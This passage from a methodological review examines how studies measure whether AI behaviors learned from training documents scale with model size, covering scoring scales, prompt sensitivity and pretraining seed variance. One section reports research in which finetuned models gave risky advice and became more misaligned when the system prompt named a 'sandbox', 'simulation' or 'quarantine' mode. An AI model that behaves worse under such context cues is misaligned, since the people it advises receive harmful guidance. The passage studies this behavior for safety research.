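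Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, found this problem in the GPT-3 family, at the same four sizes. The smaller models had seemed unable to solve any arithmetic problems. When the researchers generated more test problems, every model scored above chance, and the scores improved smoothly with size.

Adding questions has limited use when correct replies are very rare. If only 0.01% of replies are correct, researchers would need about 30,000 to see three correct ones. Reading the probability of the described reply directly from the model takes less computation, and Meinke and Evans did this in most of their experiments.

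In one version of the teacher task they couldn't do this, because the profile gave the teacher's name before the gender. Instead, they sampled 1,000 profiles per country from Llama-2 7B. For some countries the model wrote only men or only women, and a rate of 100% has no finite log-odds. The researchers therefore capped the rates at 99.9%, or 6.9 nats. If the true rate was 99.99%, the capped value was 2.3 nats too low, an error larger than any effect they measured in the teacher task. Converting to log-odds therefore doesn't remove a floor or ceiling if the probabilities come from counting replies.

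### Sudden jumps between sizes

Scores on antonyms and calling codes both rise from 0% in Babbage to 40% in Curie. Researchers call an ability emergent if it is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, particularly if it appears suddenly. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that many such jumps come from the way researchers score the answers.

Their argument starts from the observation that a model's average error per token usually falls smoothly with size. They write this error as (N/c)^α, where c is a positive constant and α is negative. The chance of getting one token right is then

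p = exp(−(N/c)^α),

which also rises smoothly. But if an answer counts only when all L of its tokens are right, the score is roughly p^L. For a five-token answer, raising p from 50% to 70% to 90% raises the score from 3% to 17% to 59%. Someone who sees only the scores might think the ability appeared suddenly.

When Schaeffer and colleagues counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, the jumps in GPT-3's arithmetic scores disappeared. In BIG-Bench, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two measures that score each answer as right or wrong. The chatbot study also scores each reply as right or wrong, so its jumps could also come from the scoring.

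A rough calculation suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. Between Curie and Davinci, the antonym score rises from 40% to 70%, an increase in log-odds of about 0.88 nats for each tenfold increase in model size. If the same slope held for smaller models, Babbage would score about 26% on antonyms and 31% on calling codes. Even with the most favorable rounding, the predictions are at least 18%, but Babbage scores below 5% on both. The drop from Curie to Babbage is therefore steeper than a smooth trend in log-odds would give, perhaps because Babbage doesn't know many antonyms or calling codes.

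Later studies have also found jumps that remain with smoother measures. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same data. On exam questions and math problems, all three stayed at the level of guessing until their pretraining loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved. The same threshold appeared when the researchers measured the probability of the correct answer on the exam questions. Models of different sizes with the same loss performed about equally well, so the threshold depended on how well a model had learned its training text, not on size itself.

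Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, suggest that chance determines which models' scores jump. They reset the last layers of a 0.5B Qwen model in 80 random ways and trained each copy on news text mixed with 10% exam questions. The copies split into two groups, one that scored near 0% because it hadn't learned the answer format, and one that scored at least as well as guessing. The copies also formed two groups on a smooth measure of error. All copies of a 1.5B model learned the format.

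If chatbot training works the same way, Curie's 40% on antonyms may not be close to any single run's score. All three runs could have scored near 40%, or one could have scored near 100% and the other two near 10%. Publishing each run's score would show which happened.

The debate continues, partly because the two sides study different tasks. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes an analysis of thousands of models that found no sharp transition on any of twelve public benchmarks. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends using continuous scores and checking easy and hard cases separately before claiming that an ability is emergent. The advice to separate easy and hard cases applies to the chatbot averages, which combine a task that Ada can mostly do with two that even Davinci can't.

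### How the scale changes the size trend

Changing the scale can make a rise look more or less sudden, but Davinci's score stays above Ada's on any scale where higher numbers mean more of the behavior. The document effect is more fragile because it is a difference between two scores. The following table applies a constant shift of 0.58 nats, the average effect in the medical-advice experiment, to several starting points:

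| Without documents | After a 0.58-nat shift | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.8% | 0.8 points |
| 20% | 31% | 11 points |
| 50% | 64% | 14 points |
| 95% | 97% | 2 points |
| 99% | 99.4% | 0.4 points |

Suppose a small, a medium and a large model show a behavior 1%, 50% and 95% of the time without the documents, and the documents raise the log-odds of the behavior by the same amount in all three. In percentage points, the effect is 0.8 for the small model, 14 for the medium one and 2 for the large one, so a researcher could report a non-monotonic trend with model size.

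The first row applies to Meinke and Evans, whose models had a median probability of 1% of answering "Sure" to questions about body parts. Even an increase of 0.94 nats, the top of their confidence interval, would only raise that probability from 1% to 2.5%, which is below the 3% they give.

### Which trends survive any change of scale

Psychologists have dealt with this problem for decades. In statistics, two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the level of the other. Training on the documents therefore interacts with model size if its effect grows or shrinks as models get larger.

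*On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a 100-kilometer trip, on which driving at 50 km/h instead of 40 saves 30 minutes, while driving at 70 instead of 60 saves about 14. Speed and travel time are both valid scales, so whether the two increases are equal depends on which one is used.

Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, worked out when the choice of scale doesn't matter. Psychologists measure how often people recall a word, but they want to know how much information is in memory. Usually they know only that more information means better recall, not the shape of the curve connecting the two. Loftus showed that only crossover interactions, in which the order of the conditions changes, then support a conclusion about memory. Any other interaction between two factors with two levels each can disappear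 if the scale is stretched in the right places.

Applied to two model sizes, the rule leaves two ways in which a difference in document effects can survive every change of scale:

- The documents raise the behavior at one size and lower it at the other.
- One model starts at or below the other and ends at or above it, and at least one of the two gaps is real.

The charter experiment by Baines and colleagues meets the second condition. Compliance with the two untrained clauses rose from 26% to 37% in Gemma 3 27B and from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air. The second range contains the first, so the document effect is greater in GLM-4.5-Air on every scale that preserves the order of scores, although the two models differ in much more than size.

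The chatbot trend may not hold on every scale. Davinci went from 2% to 37%, and Ada ended at 10%. If Ada started at 2% or higher, Davinci's effect is larger on every scale. If Ada started below 2%, a scale that stretches that low range enough could make the two effects equal or make Ada's larger. Sampling a few hundred replies from Ada before finetuning might have settled this.

The teacher study does better, because models of all sizes started from similar probabilities. If the starting points are equal, the model that ends higher has the larger effect on any scale. The small rise in that study could still be due to chance, but the choice of log-odds is unlikely to explain it.

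Wagenmakers and colleagues call the special cases of equal starting points and effects of exactly zero "borderline nonremovable". They warn that a small difference is easy to mistake for no difference when scores are near a floor or ceiling. A null result such as the one for Gemma 3 4B is therefore strong evidence of a size trend only if that model's scores were far enough from the floor and ceiling to show a change.

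#### More than two sizes

With at least three model sizes and three amounts of documents, researchers can use a further test called double cancellation. The following numbers come from an example by Loftus, relabeled here as scores for language models:

| Model | No documents | Some documents | Many documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Medium | 45% | 50% | 65% |
| Small | 10% | 35% | 55% |

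Suppose there is some scale on which the documents have the same effect at every size. On that scale, each score is the sum of one number for the model and one for the amount of documents. The table then implies the following:

1. Large + some > medium + many, because 70% is more than 65%.
2. Medium + none > small + some, because 45% is more than 35%.
3. Adding these and canceling "medium" and "some" from both sides gives large + none > small + many.

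The large model scores 50% without documents, and the small model scores 55% with many documents. No scale can make the effect of documents the same for both models, so the effect does depend on size, even though the order of the models never changes.

Berglund and colleagues varied both the number of descriptions and the model size, so their data may be suitable for this test. But real scores are noisy, so a violation could be due to chance. *The monotonic linear model* (2026) provides a statistical test for whether a change of scale could remove an interaction.

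Even in psychology, few researchers check whether a change of scale could remove an interaction. Wagenmakers and colleagues found 66 significant interactions in one year of a journal on aging, and only four were clearly of the kind that no change of scale can remove. When they showed 100 psychologists and students an example of a removable interaction, only four recognized the problem.

### Larger models are better at the tasks themselves

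A fair scale doesn't help if small models fail because they lack the skill a task requires. A model can learn that Aardvark gives calling codes and still be unable to give the code for Zimbabwe. To see how much this matters, Berglund and colleagues tested the same base models without finetuning and put the instruction in the prompt. Each prompt contained solved examples of other instructions, then an instruction such as "Answer the question in German" and a question.

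Larger models did better on this test too, so part of the rise in the chatbot scores probably reflects general ability. At every model size, scores were higher with the instruction in the prompt than with training on documents, and the gap widened between the 6.7B and 175B models. The ratio between the two scores showed no consistent pattern. The researchers thought that larger models and less noisy experiments might clarify how it varies with size.

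Even the smallest models could recall the descriptions after training on enough of them, but they improved much less at acting on the descriptions. Their recall is some evidence against the prediction that small models could not state the link between a chatbot and its behavior, but the researchers scored recall by keywords, which word association could also produce.

These results suggest dividing a correct reply into three steps:

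score = recall × use × skill.

Recall is the chance that the model remembers the description, use is the chance that it then tries to follow it, and skill is the chance that it succeeds when it tries. If recall is close to 100% at every size, the size trend must come from use, skill, or both. The model's score when the instruction is in the prompt is a rough measure of skill.

There are two obvious ways to correct for skill, and they can give opposite answers. In this invented example, neither model shows the behavior before training:

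| Measure | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Score with the instruction in the prompt | 20% | 80% |
| Score after training on documents | 10% | 40% |
| Difference between the two | 10 points | 40 points |
| Second score divided by the first | 50% | 50% |

The document effect is four times as large in the large model as in the small one. Dividing each model's effect by its general ability gives the same ratio for both, which suggests that they use what they have read equally well. But subtracting the effect from general ability leaves a larger gap for the large model, which suggests that it uses what it has read less well.

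Subtracting one score from the other assumes that extra skill adds the same number of points to both. This is implausible near zero, since a model that scores 5% with the instruction in the prompt can't score more than 5 points lower with the documents. Small models will then appear to make good use of the documents just because they score so low with the instruction.

Division fits the three steps better, but it assumes that a model is as likely to succeed at following a remembered description as a written instruction. If the model sometimes shows the behavior without documents, researchers should first subtract that baseline from both scores. Division also becomes unreliable when skill is low. If a model gets 2 out of 100 replies right with the instruction and 1 out of 100 right after training, the ratio is 50%, but one more correct reply after training would make it 100%.

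Division is also a problem because the prompt test measures more than skill. A small base model might be able to write German but fail to follow an instruction to do so. If it fails to act on remembered descriptions for the same reason, dividing by its prompt score removes part of the difference researchers want to study. Finetuning may also have added or removed skills, which the test on base models can't detect.

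Greater ability doesn't always raise scores, either. Albatross should answer true-or-false questions incorrectly, so a score of zero means that nearly all replies were correct, irrelevant or unclear. A model that guessed would answer incorrectly about half the time. A less knowledgeable model could therefore score higher by accident, and the usual correction for ability would go in the wrong direction.

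Researchers could avoid some of these problems by scoring each model only on questions it can answer when the instruction is in the prompt. For Aardvark, that would mean countries whose calling codes the model knows. Large models would then face harder questions than small ones, so it would also be worth comparing all the models on the questions they can all answer.

Describing behaviors that require almost no skill would be simpler still. Quokka's task requires almost none, but a model can succeed at it by copying a phrase from the descriptions. A chatbot that always replies with a single word would be a better choice. Even Ada could reply that way, the descriptions would not contain the answers, and researchers could read the probability of stopping after one word directly from the model.

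## Does the trend depend on how the test question is worded?

The wording of a test question can change a score more than model size does. In the chatbot study, Davinci, the 175B GPT-3, scored from 5% to 42% depending on the prompt, while the smallest and largest models differed by at most 28 points on any one prompt. Scores still rose with model size on most of the prompts.

### Seven prompts in the chatbot study

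The main chatbot scores come from a prompt that Berglund and colleagues named Simple v2. It reads "Pangolin is given the input 'What's the weather like?'" and leaves the model to continue after "Pangolin:". They also tried four others:

- Simple v1 puts the question after the word "Input" and has no full sentence about Pangolin.
- Weak CoT presents a user's question and then asks, "How would Pangolin respond to this?"
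- Python imitates a programming session in which Pangolin is a function and the model predicts its output.
- Strong CoT copies the format of the training demonstrations, including the chatbot's note about what it must do.

CoT stands for chain of thought, which means reasoning written out before an answer. Two more versions put a worked example before the Weak CoT and Python prompts, showing one of the auxiliary chatbots performing its task. The average scores on the seven tasks were as follows:

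| Prompt | Ada (0.4B) | Babbage (1.3B) | Curie (6.7B) | Davinci (175B) | Rise per tenfold increase in size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong CoT | 14% | 18% | 20% | 42% | 10.6 points |
| Simple v2 (default) | 10% | 14% | 29% | 37% | 10.6 points |
| Weak CoT | 9% | 14% | 19% | 34% | 9.4 points |
| Simple v1 | 9% | 13% | 16% | 29% | 7.5 points |
| Python | 0% | 1% | 7% | 19% | 7.5 points |
| Weak CoT with example | 5% | 7% | 3% | 8% | 0.8 points |
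| Python with example | 3% | 1% | 1% | 5% | 1.0 points |

The last column gives the slope of the straight line that best fits the four scores when size is on a logarithmic scale.

Berglund and colleagues say that scaling "is robust to different choices of prompt". This is a fair description of the five prompts without a worked example, where the score rises at every step from Ada to Davinci. In a standard analysis of variance of these prompts' 20 scores, model size accounts for about 67% of the variation and the prompt for 29%. The remaining variation, less than 5%, reflects combinations of size and prompt that score unusually high or low, and some of that must be chance.

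The claim is weaker when the other two prompts are included. Their scores stay between 1% and 8% with no steady trend, although a trend would be hard to see in scores this close to zero. Across all seven prompts, model size accounts for 36% of the variation, the prompt for 50%, and the interaction between them for 14%.

The researchers included the worked example to hint that the model should act on the descriptions, but it lowered Davinci's score on the Weak CoT prompt by 26 points and Ada's by only 4. Perhaps larger models are better at picking up a pattern from the prompt, so they copied the example's task instead of performing their own. Reading the replies would show whether this happened.

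#### The version with two documents

The prompt mattered more in the harder version of the test, where the model had to combine two documents. In this version, Simple v1 did particularly well on the German task, though it had scored below Simple v2 at every model size in the main experiment. When the German task was excluded, only Simple v2 and Weak CoT gave scores above zero, and Weak CoT improved only in the largest model. A researcher who had used just one of these prompts could have reported a trend or no trend, depending on which one they chose.

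GPT-3 models replied in German to most questions on the harder test with the Simple v1 prompt, although all four had scored zero on the easier test with the Simple v2 prompt. The training documents differed slightly, so the prompt may not explain the whole difference. But a score of zero with one prompt is clearly poor evidence that a model can't act on a description.

### A prompt can shift every score or favor one size

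A new wording changes the trend only if it shifts the rate of the behavior more at some model sizes than at others. If it adds five percentage points at every size, a researcher who uses it will overstate how often models show the behavior but still get the slope right.

Curie's scores are an example of the second problem. It scored 29% on Simple v2 and 20% on Strong CoT, while the other three models all did better on Strong CoT. On Simple v2, the default prompt, more than half of the total rise comes between Babbage and Curie. On the other four prompts without a worked example, most of the rise comes between Curie and Davinci. The sudden improvement at Curie's size, which looked like a possible emergent ability, may therefore be partly due to a prompt that happened to suit Curie.

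The Python prompt seems especially bad for the smallest models. Ada averaged 0%, so it had almost stopped giving even Quokka's fixed phrase, which accounted for most of Ada's score on the default prompt. Davinci kept about half of its default score.

The two problems are hard to tell apart when scores are low. Suppose a wording lowers the log-odds of the behavior by 1 nat at every size. Davinci would go from 37% to 18% and Ada from 10% to 4%. The gap between them would shrink from 27 percentage points to 14, even though the wording had the same effect on both models in log-odds.

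### Cue words that bring back bad behavior

A single word in the prompt can undo much of what the documents seem to have taught. O'Brien and colleagues showed this with their 120B model, which they had midtrained on documents that confine misbehavior to a specially marked context. They then finetuned it on risky medical, financial and sports advice, with the marker in the system prompt (the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's question). The standard test leaves the marker out and tells the model only "You are an AI assistant." For the cue test, they added a mode to that sentence, again without using the marker:

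| Mode named in the prompt | Misaligned replies to requests for advice | Misaligned replies on six other tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 17% |
| Sandbox | 38% | 27% |
| Simulation | 43% | 33% |
| Quarantine | 51% | 37% |

Before the finetuning on risky advice, all four prompts produced bad behavior 0% of the time on requests for advice and 2% of the time on the other tests, so the cue words alone are not enough to cause it. They seem to work because they resemble the prompts the model saw during finetuning.

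With the standard prompt, a comparable model without the documents gave misaligned replies to 49% of requests for advice, so the documents appear to have reduced misalignment by 28 percentage points. When the prompt included the word "quarantine", the model with the documents was about as misaligned as that baseline. The documents may still have reduced misalignment in this case, because the baseline might also behave worse when told it is in quarantine mode.

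The cue test covered only one model size, so it can't show whether sensitivity to cues grows or shrinks as models get larger. The comparison of 30B, 120B and 550B models used no cues. If the 550B model is less easily misled by a word like "sandbox" than the 120B model, adding cues would make its results look better relative to the 120B model's.

In a separate experiment, O'Brien and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward models for giving bad advice while obeying formatting rules, such as a ban on exclamation marks. The models were then more misaligned when the test questions included similar rules. A phrase unrelated to safety can therefore act as a cue for misaligned behavior.

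### Are larger models less sensitive to wording?

Much of the research on this question starts from *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023), which kept the wording of each prompt and changed only its formatting, such as capital letters, spacing and the punctuation between fields. Across 53 tasks, the median gap between the best and worst of ten random formats was 7.5 points. The largest reported gap was 76 points, in LLaMA-2 13B.

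They also tested how often changing the format reverses a comparison between two model sizes. When either LLaMA-2 13B or 70B beat the other by at least 2 points in one format, the result reversed by at least 2 points in a different format about 14% of the time. In 76% of those reversals, both results were statistically significant. More test questions would not have prevented the contradiction, because each format reliably measured something slightly different.

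Sclar and colleagues found that prompt sensitivity remained in larger models. The best evidence that it shrinks with size comes from Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*. They broke down a model's confidence in the correct answer into contributions from combinations of words in the question, and measured how much these contributions changed with the prompt template. Across 50 open models, sensitivity fell steadily with size within each series. It was also higher in base models than in chat models, and in mixture-of-experts models than in dense ones. The trend with size also held when they paraphrased the prompts.

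Their measure can detect changes inside a model that don't alter its answer. Studies of models' answers give less consistent results. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, added typos, stray characters, irrelevant context and paraphrases to standard tests. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) changed the format of multiple-choice questions about images. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, cites an earlier comparison of two Llama-2 chat models.

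| Models | Measure | Smaller models | Largest model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 chat | Standard deviation across prompts | 13.3 points at 7B | 15.6 points at 70B | Sadrieh |
| Llama 3.1 | Average drop in the worst case | 11.5 points at 8B | 5.7 points at 70B | Romanou and colleagues |
| Qwen3 | Average drop in the worst case | 4.6 points at 4B, 6.6 at 8B | 3.6 points at 32B | Romanou and colleagues |
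| Qwen2.5-VL | Variation across formats | 7.1 points at 7B | 2.6 points at 32B | *Unexplored flaws* |
| Gemma 3 | Variation across formats | 3.9 points | 5.9 points at 27B | *Unexplored flaws* |

Sensitivity is lower in the largest model in three of the five rows and higher in the other two. Nearly all of this research measures whether models answer questions correctly, which may not reliably predict whether they act on a description. *SyPS* (2026) is more relevant because it measures sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Its least sensitive model on average was Llama-3.3-70B, but models between 7B and 14B differed widely.

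If small models are usually more sensitive to wording, an awkward prompt will lower their scores more and make a rising trend look steeper. But in the chatbot study, the range of scores across the seven prompts grew with model size, from 14 points for Ada to 37 for Davinci. This is partly because Ada's scores were already too low to fall much.

### How much of this comes from rigid scoring?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity to prompt wording comes from the scoring. A new prompt may lead a model to phrase a correct answer differently, and a program that looks for an exact form then marks it wrong. They tested seven models with 12 prompt templates and scored the answers both by fixed rules and by asking another language model whether each answer was correct. On one set of science questions, the standard deviation of Gemma 2's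 accuracy across prompts was 28 points with fixed rules and 0.5 points with the model as judge. Using the model as judge also made the ranking of four open models more consistent, raising the average correlation between prompts from 0.30 to 0.92.

Human graders mostly agreed with the judge. For 73% of questions, all 12 prompts led to the same verdict. Fixed rules also worked well for mathematics, where the program could recognize equivalent expressions, so the problem is bad rules rather than fixed rules in general.

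The chatbot study scored six of its seven tasks with fixed rules. Quokka's reply had to contain "I am helpful, honest, and harmless", with or without the second comma, so the same three adjectives in another order would count as wrong. In the name task, the name had to come first or be in quotation marks. A prompt that leads the model to put its whole reply in quotation marks could raise the score without changing what the model knows. Having a judge rescore the saved replies would show how much of the variation between prompts comes from rules like these.

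A judge could also be too generous and give credit for "I would answer in German", which shows that the model remembers the description but not that it acts on it. Scoring cannot explain the cue test results, because the same graders judged the replies to every prompt.

### Choosing the prompts

Researchers can address this by testing every model on the same large set of prompts, with and without the documents, and calculating a separate slope of the document effect for each prompt. They can then report how those slopes vary. In the chatbot study, the slopes for seven prompts range from 0.8 to 10.6 points per tenfold increase in size, with a median of 7.5, though these are slopes of raw scores, not document effects. All seven are positive, which is better evidence for a rise than the default prompt alone, but the default prompt's slope is tied for the steepest.

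Seven prompts are too few to measure the average slope well. Their slopes have a standard deviation of about 4.2 points. If a larger set varied as much, the average slope across 30 randomly chosen prompts would have a standard error of about 0.8 points. Fewer may be enough for some purposes, since Hua and colleagues found that 12 templates gave nearly the same results as more than 100 on one benchmark.

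Testing many prompt wordings doesn't necessarily require many more replies. Sadrieh found that 54% of the variability on individual questions came from the interaction between wording and question, so a wording that is bad for one question may be fine for the next. Assigning wordings to questions at random, instead of using one wording for all 100, would average out much of this variability without more replies, though estimating a slope for each wording would still require more.

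Researchers should also settle on the prompts before they see any results. Berglund and colleagues chose Simple v2 partly because it scored better than Simple v1, and they revised Weak CoT until it did well on a set of test questions. They are open about both decisions, and they had other good reasons to prefer Simple v2. For example, it doesn't encourage a model to recite the description first. But a prompt chosen for its high scores will tend to suit whichever model the researchers tried it on, as will a learning rate chosen the same way. With Simple v1 as the default, the published gap between Ada and Davinci would have been 20 points instead of 27.

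## How much can two, three or four model sizes show?

The chatbot averages for GPT-3 summarize 8,400 replies, but the replies come from only four pretrained models. The study therefore has four data points on whether the behavior grows with size, and more questions or finetuning runs would not increase that number.

Pretraining involves chance too. If OpenAI had trained Curie twice, the second Curie would have behaved somewhat differently, and every finetuning run of the existing Curie shares whatever luck it had. As Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) put it in *The MultiBERTs*, results from one pretrained model apply to that model and may not hold for the procedure that produced it. Leaving aside the choice of test questions, the variance of the average score at one size is

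P + F / k,

where P is the variance between pretraining runs, F is the variance between finetuning runs of the same model, and k is the number of finetuning runs. Raising k shrinks only the second term.

Counting finetuning runs as separate models can change the estimated effect of model size. In *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) pretrained BERT, an older language model, at five sizes with ten seeds each, and finetuned every model five times. Treating the 50 results per size as independent, they estimated that the largest model did worse than the smallest on at least 6% of questions. The estimate fell to about 4% when they merged the five finetuning runs from each pretraining seed.

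Adding test questions helps even less. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), changing only the finetuning seed moved scores about twice as much as one would expect from having only 1,000 test questions.

### How often would luck produce a steady rise?

If model size has no effect, every order of the scores is equally likely. Four scores have 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 possible orders, and only one of them rises at every step.

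| Number of sizes | Possible orders | Chance of a steady rise | Chance of a steady rise or fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1/2 (50%) | 1 (100%) |
| 3 | 6 | 1/6 (17%) | 1/3 (33%) |
| 4 | 24 | 1/24 (4.2%) | 1/12 (8.3%) |
| 5 | 120 | 1/120 (0.8%) | 1/60 (1.7%) |

A test that uses only the order of the scores can't give a lower chance probability than this, however steep the rise. Researchers usually want a probability below 5%. That is impossible with two or three sizes, and possible with four only if the researchers predicted a rise in advance. The chatbot averages rise at every step, so their one-sided probability is 1/24. In the original form of the teacher task, one neighboring pair is out of order. Four of the 24 possible orders have at most one such swap, so the probability is 1/6.

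Non-monotonic results are even easier to get by chance. With three sizes, the middle one is highest in a third of the possible orderings, so the peak at 120B among the three Nemotron models would not be surprising even if size had no effect.

Repeating a test on the same models doesn't let us multiply these probabilities. The chatbot scores rise at every step on five different prompts, but if Davinci happened to come from a lucky pretraining run, that could raise its scores on all five. The teacher study used the same GPT-3 sizes, so its results may reflect the same luck. A second model family does provide new evidence. The probability that two families of three sizes both rise at every step by chance is 1/6 × 1/6 = 1/36, slightly lower than the 1/24 for four sizes of one family.

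### A line through each GPT-3 result

Comparing only the order of the scores leaves out how far apart they are. Fitting a straight line takes those distances into account but requires more assumptions. Let x be the base-10 logarithm of the number of parameters in billions, so that the slope of the line is the change in score per tenfold increase in size.

| Model | Parameters | x | x minus its mean | Chatbot score | Teacher effect (nats) |
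|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 0.4B | −0.398 | −1.094 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| Babbage | 1.3B | 0.114 | −0.582 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Curie | 6.7B | 0.826 | 0.130 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Davinci | 175B | 2.243 | 1.547 | 0.37 | 0.52 |

For the chatbot scores, the calculation goes as follows:

1. The mean of x is 0.696 and the mean score is 0.225.
2. The squares of the fourth column add up to 3.946.
3. Multiplying each number in that column by the score minus its mean, and adding the results, gives 0.419. The slope is 0.419 / 3.946 = 0.106.
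4. The four scores differ from the line by −0.009, −0.023, 0.051 and −0.019. The squares of these differences add up to 0.0036. Dividing by 2 and taking the square root gives a typical miss of 0.042. The divisor is 2 because the line's slope and height use up two of the four data points, leaving two degrees of freedom.
5. The standard error of the slope is 0.042 / √3.946 = 0.021.
6. With two degrees of freedom, a 95% interval extends 4.30 standard errors on each side, so it runs from 0.014 to 0.198.

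The data are therefore compatible with a rise of 1 to 20 percentage points per tenfold increase in size. With many model sizes, the multiplier in the last step would be 1.96 instead of 4.30.

For the teacher effects, step 3 gives 0.407 / 3.946 = 0.103 nats. The typical miss is 0.093 nats, the standard error is 0.047, and the 95% interval runs from −0.10 to 0.30. The two slopes look almost identical, but one is in units of probability and the other in nats.

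The chatbot result only just excludes a flat trend. Converting the scores to log-odds first gives a slope of 0.64 nats, with an interval from −0.04 to 1.32, which includes zero. Leaving out Quokka's fixed phrase keeps the slope near 10 points but lowers the bottom of the interval to about zero, so whether the interval includes zero depends on rounding in the published scores.

Both intervals assume that the true trend is a straight line in x and that the misses are independent, follow a bell curve and have the same spread at every size. Four points are too few to check these assumptions, and there is reason to doubt that the spread is the same. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) pretrained small models with randomly chosen settings. The share of settings that came close to the best achievable loss was 7.9% at 4 million parameters and 28.1% at 134 million. So when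 researchers don't tune each size, results may vary more among small models. Finetuning noise may instead grow with model size. In the BERT experiments, two finetuning runs of the same model disagreed on 7.2% of questions at the smallest size and 8.6% at the largest.

Davinci strongly influences both lines because it is much larger than the other three models. Without it, the chatbot slope rises to 0.16 and the teacher slope falls to 0.05. Using the other average that Meinke and Evans report for Davinci, 0.69 nats instead of 0.52, would raise the teacher slope from 0.10 to 0.17.

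### Is the teacher trend flat?

Meinke and Evans are right to conclude that there are "no clear scaling trends". Their view that models' reasoning from descriptions is no current cause for concern is harder to justify, because failing to find a rise doesn't show that the trend is flat. At the top of the interval, the effect would grow by about 0.8 nats between Ada and Davinci, which is more than any effect for GPT-3 in the original form of the task.

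Showing that a trend is flat requires an equivalence test. Researchers first choose the smallest slope that would matter to them, say 0.05 nats per tenfold increase in model size. They then test whether they can reject both a slope of 0.05 or more and a slope of −0.05 or less, each at the 5% level. This is equivalent to checking that the slope's 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −0.05 and 0.05. If it does, the trend is flat for practical purposes.

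For the teacher effects, the 90% interval runs from −0.03 to 0.24, so the test fails. It would pass only if the researchers called a slope of 0.24 negligible. The version with confirmed descriptions comes closer to passing, with a slope of 0.016 and a 90% interval from −0.09 to 0.12. But 0.12 nats per tenfold increase in size is about 0.3 nats over the whole range of sizes, half the average effect in that version. With a margin of 0.05, even a slope of zero would have failed the test unless the standard error had been below 0.017, just over a third of its value in the original form.

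The teacher data do exclude a rise of 0.64 nats per tenfold increase in model size, which is the best estimate for the chatbot scores in log-odds. This fits the explanation that the two tasks measure different things. However, the chatbot estimate comes from raw scores, so it may overstate or understate the trend in the document effect.

### How much do pretraining runs differ?

Pretraining is so expensive that researchers rarely repeat it. *SPICE* (2026) used one seed per configuration and used the compute for tuning instead, as other recent pretraining studies have done. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) is the largest public exception. It added nine new training runs for each of five Pythia models between 14 million and 410 million parameters, for a total of ten runs per size including the originals.

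Larger models consistently scored higher on tasks that the models could do at all, whichever seeds were compared. But two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters had sudden spikes in training loss and performed well below the rest. A researcher with a single run per size would have had a one-in-five chance of getting one of these runs, and might have concluded that performance stops improving at that size.

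Average scores also vary much less between seeds than scores for particular behaviors do. Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, measured social stereotypes in the ten 410-million-parameter models. Overall scores on one benchmark differed by at most 3.9 points between seeds, while scores for stereotypes about physical appearance differed by up to 19.4. Some of this variation may come from the test. Van der Wal and colleagues attribute the large variance they saw in bias scores to unreliable benchmarks, such as those with too few questions.

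Evidence from larger models is similar. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in benchmark accuracy across eight seeds of a 1.3B model, even when every run read the data in the same order. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) comes closer to measuring a document effect because it tests the effect of adding a dataset. It compares 3B models trained with and without a first stage on synthetic data, using three seeds for each. The synthetic stage raised the average benchmark score by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points across the three seeds. Its effect on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9, so a single seed could have shown a positive or a negative effect.

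Document-induced behavior is a specific behavior, so it probably varies more like the grammar or stereotype scores than like a benchmark average. Researchers could check this directly by running the teacher task on all ten of the largest PolyPythias models, which have 410 million parameters each, and measuring how much the effect differs between them. Ada, which is about the same size, shifted by 0.31 nats in that task.

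Chance can even determine the shape of a trend. Zhao and colleagues trained small models on counting and addition with hundreds of seeds, then tested them on longer problems than they had trained on. At many sizes, the runs split into successes and failures, as in their experiment with Qwen. When they tracked each seed number across sizes, accuracy rose smoothly for some seeds and jumped suddenly for others. On counting, average accuracy fell over some ranges of size because fewer runs succeeded, although the successful ones kept improving. Using the same seed number at every size doesn't help, because it produces unrelated starting weights in models of different sizes.

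### Trends that reversed or never settled

A trend can also be real over the sizes tested and then change direction. The best-known cases come from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest for tasks on which larger models do worse. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the 11 winners out of 99 entries. In one winning task, models had to repeat a sentence containing a typo, and larger models corrected the typo more often. The researchers suggest that larger models rely more on what they learned in pretraining and less on the prompt, a tendency that would also favor document-induced behavior.

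The contest's original models had up to 280 billion parameters. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) then tested Google's PaLM models at 1, 8, 62 and 540 billion. Performance still got steadily worse with size on only four of the 11 tasks. On six, it fell and then recovered, and on one it improved throughout. Adding one solved example to the prompt turned those four declines into U-shaped or flat trends. Trends can also reverse in the other direction, as on one of the winning tasks, where performance first improved with size and then got worse.

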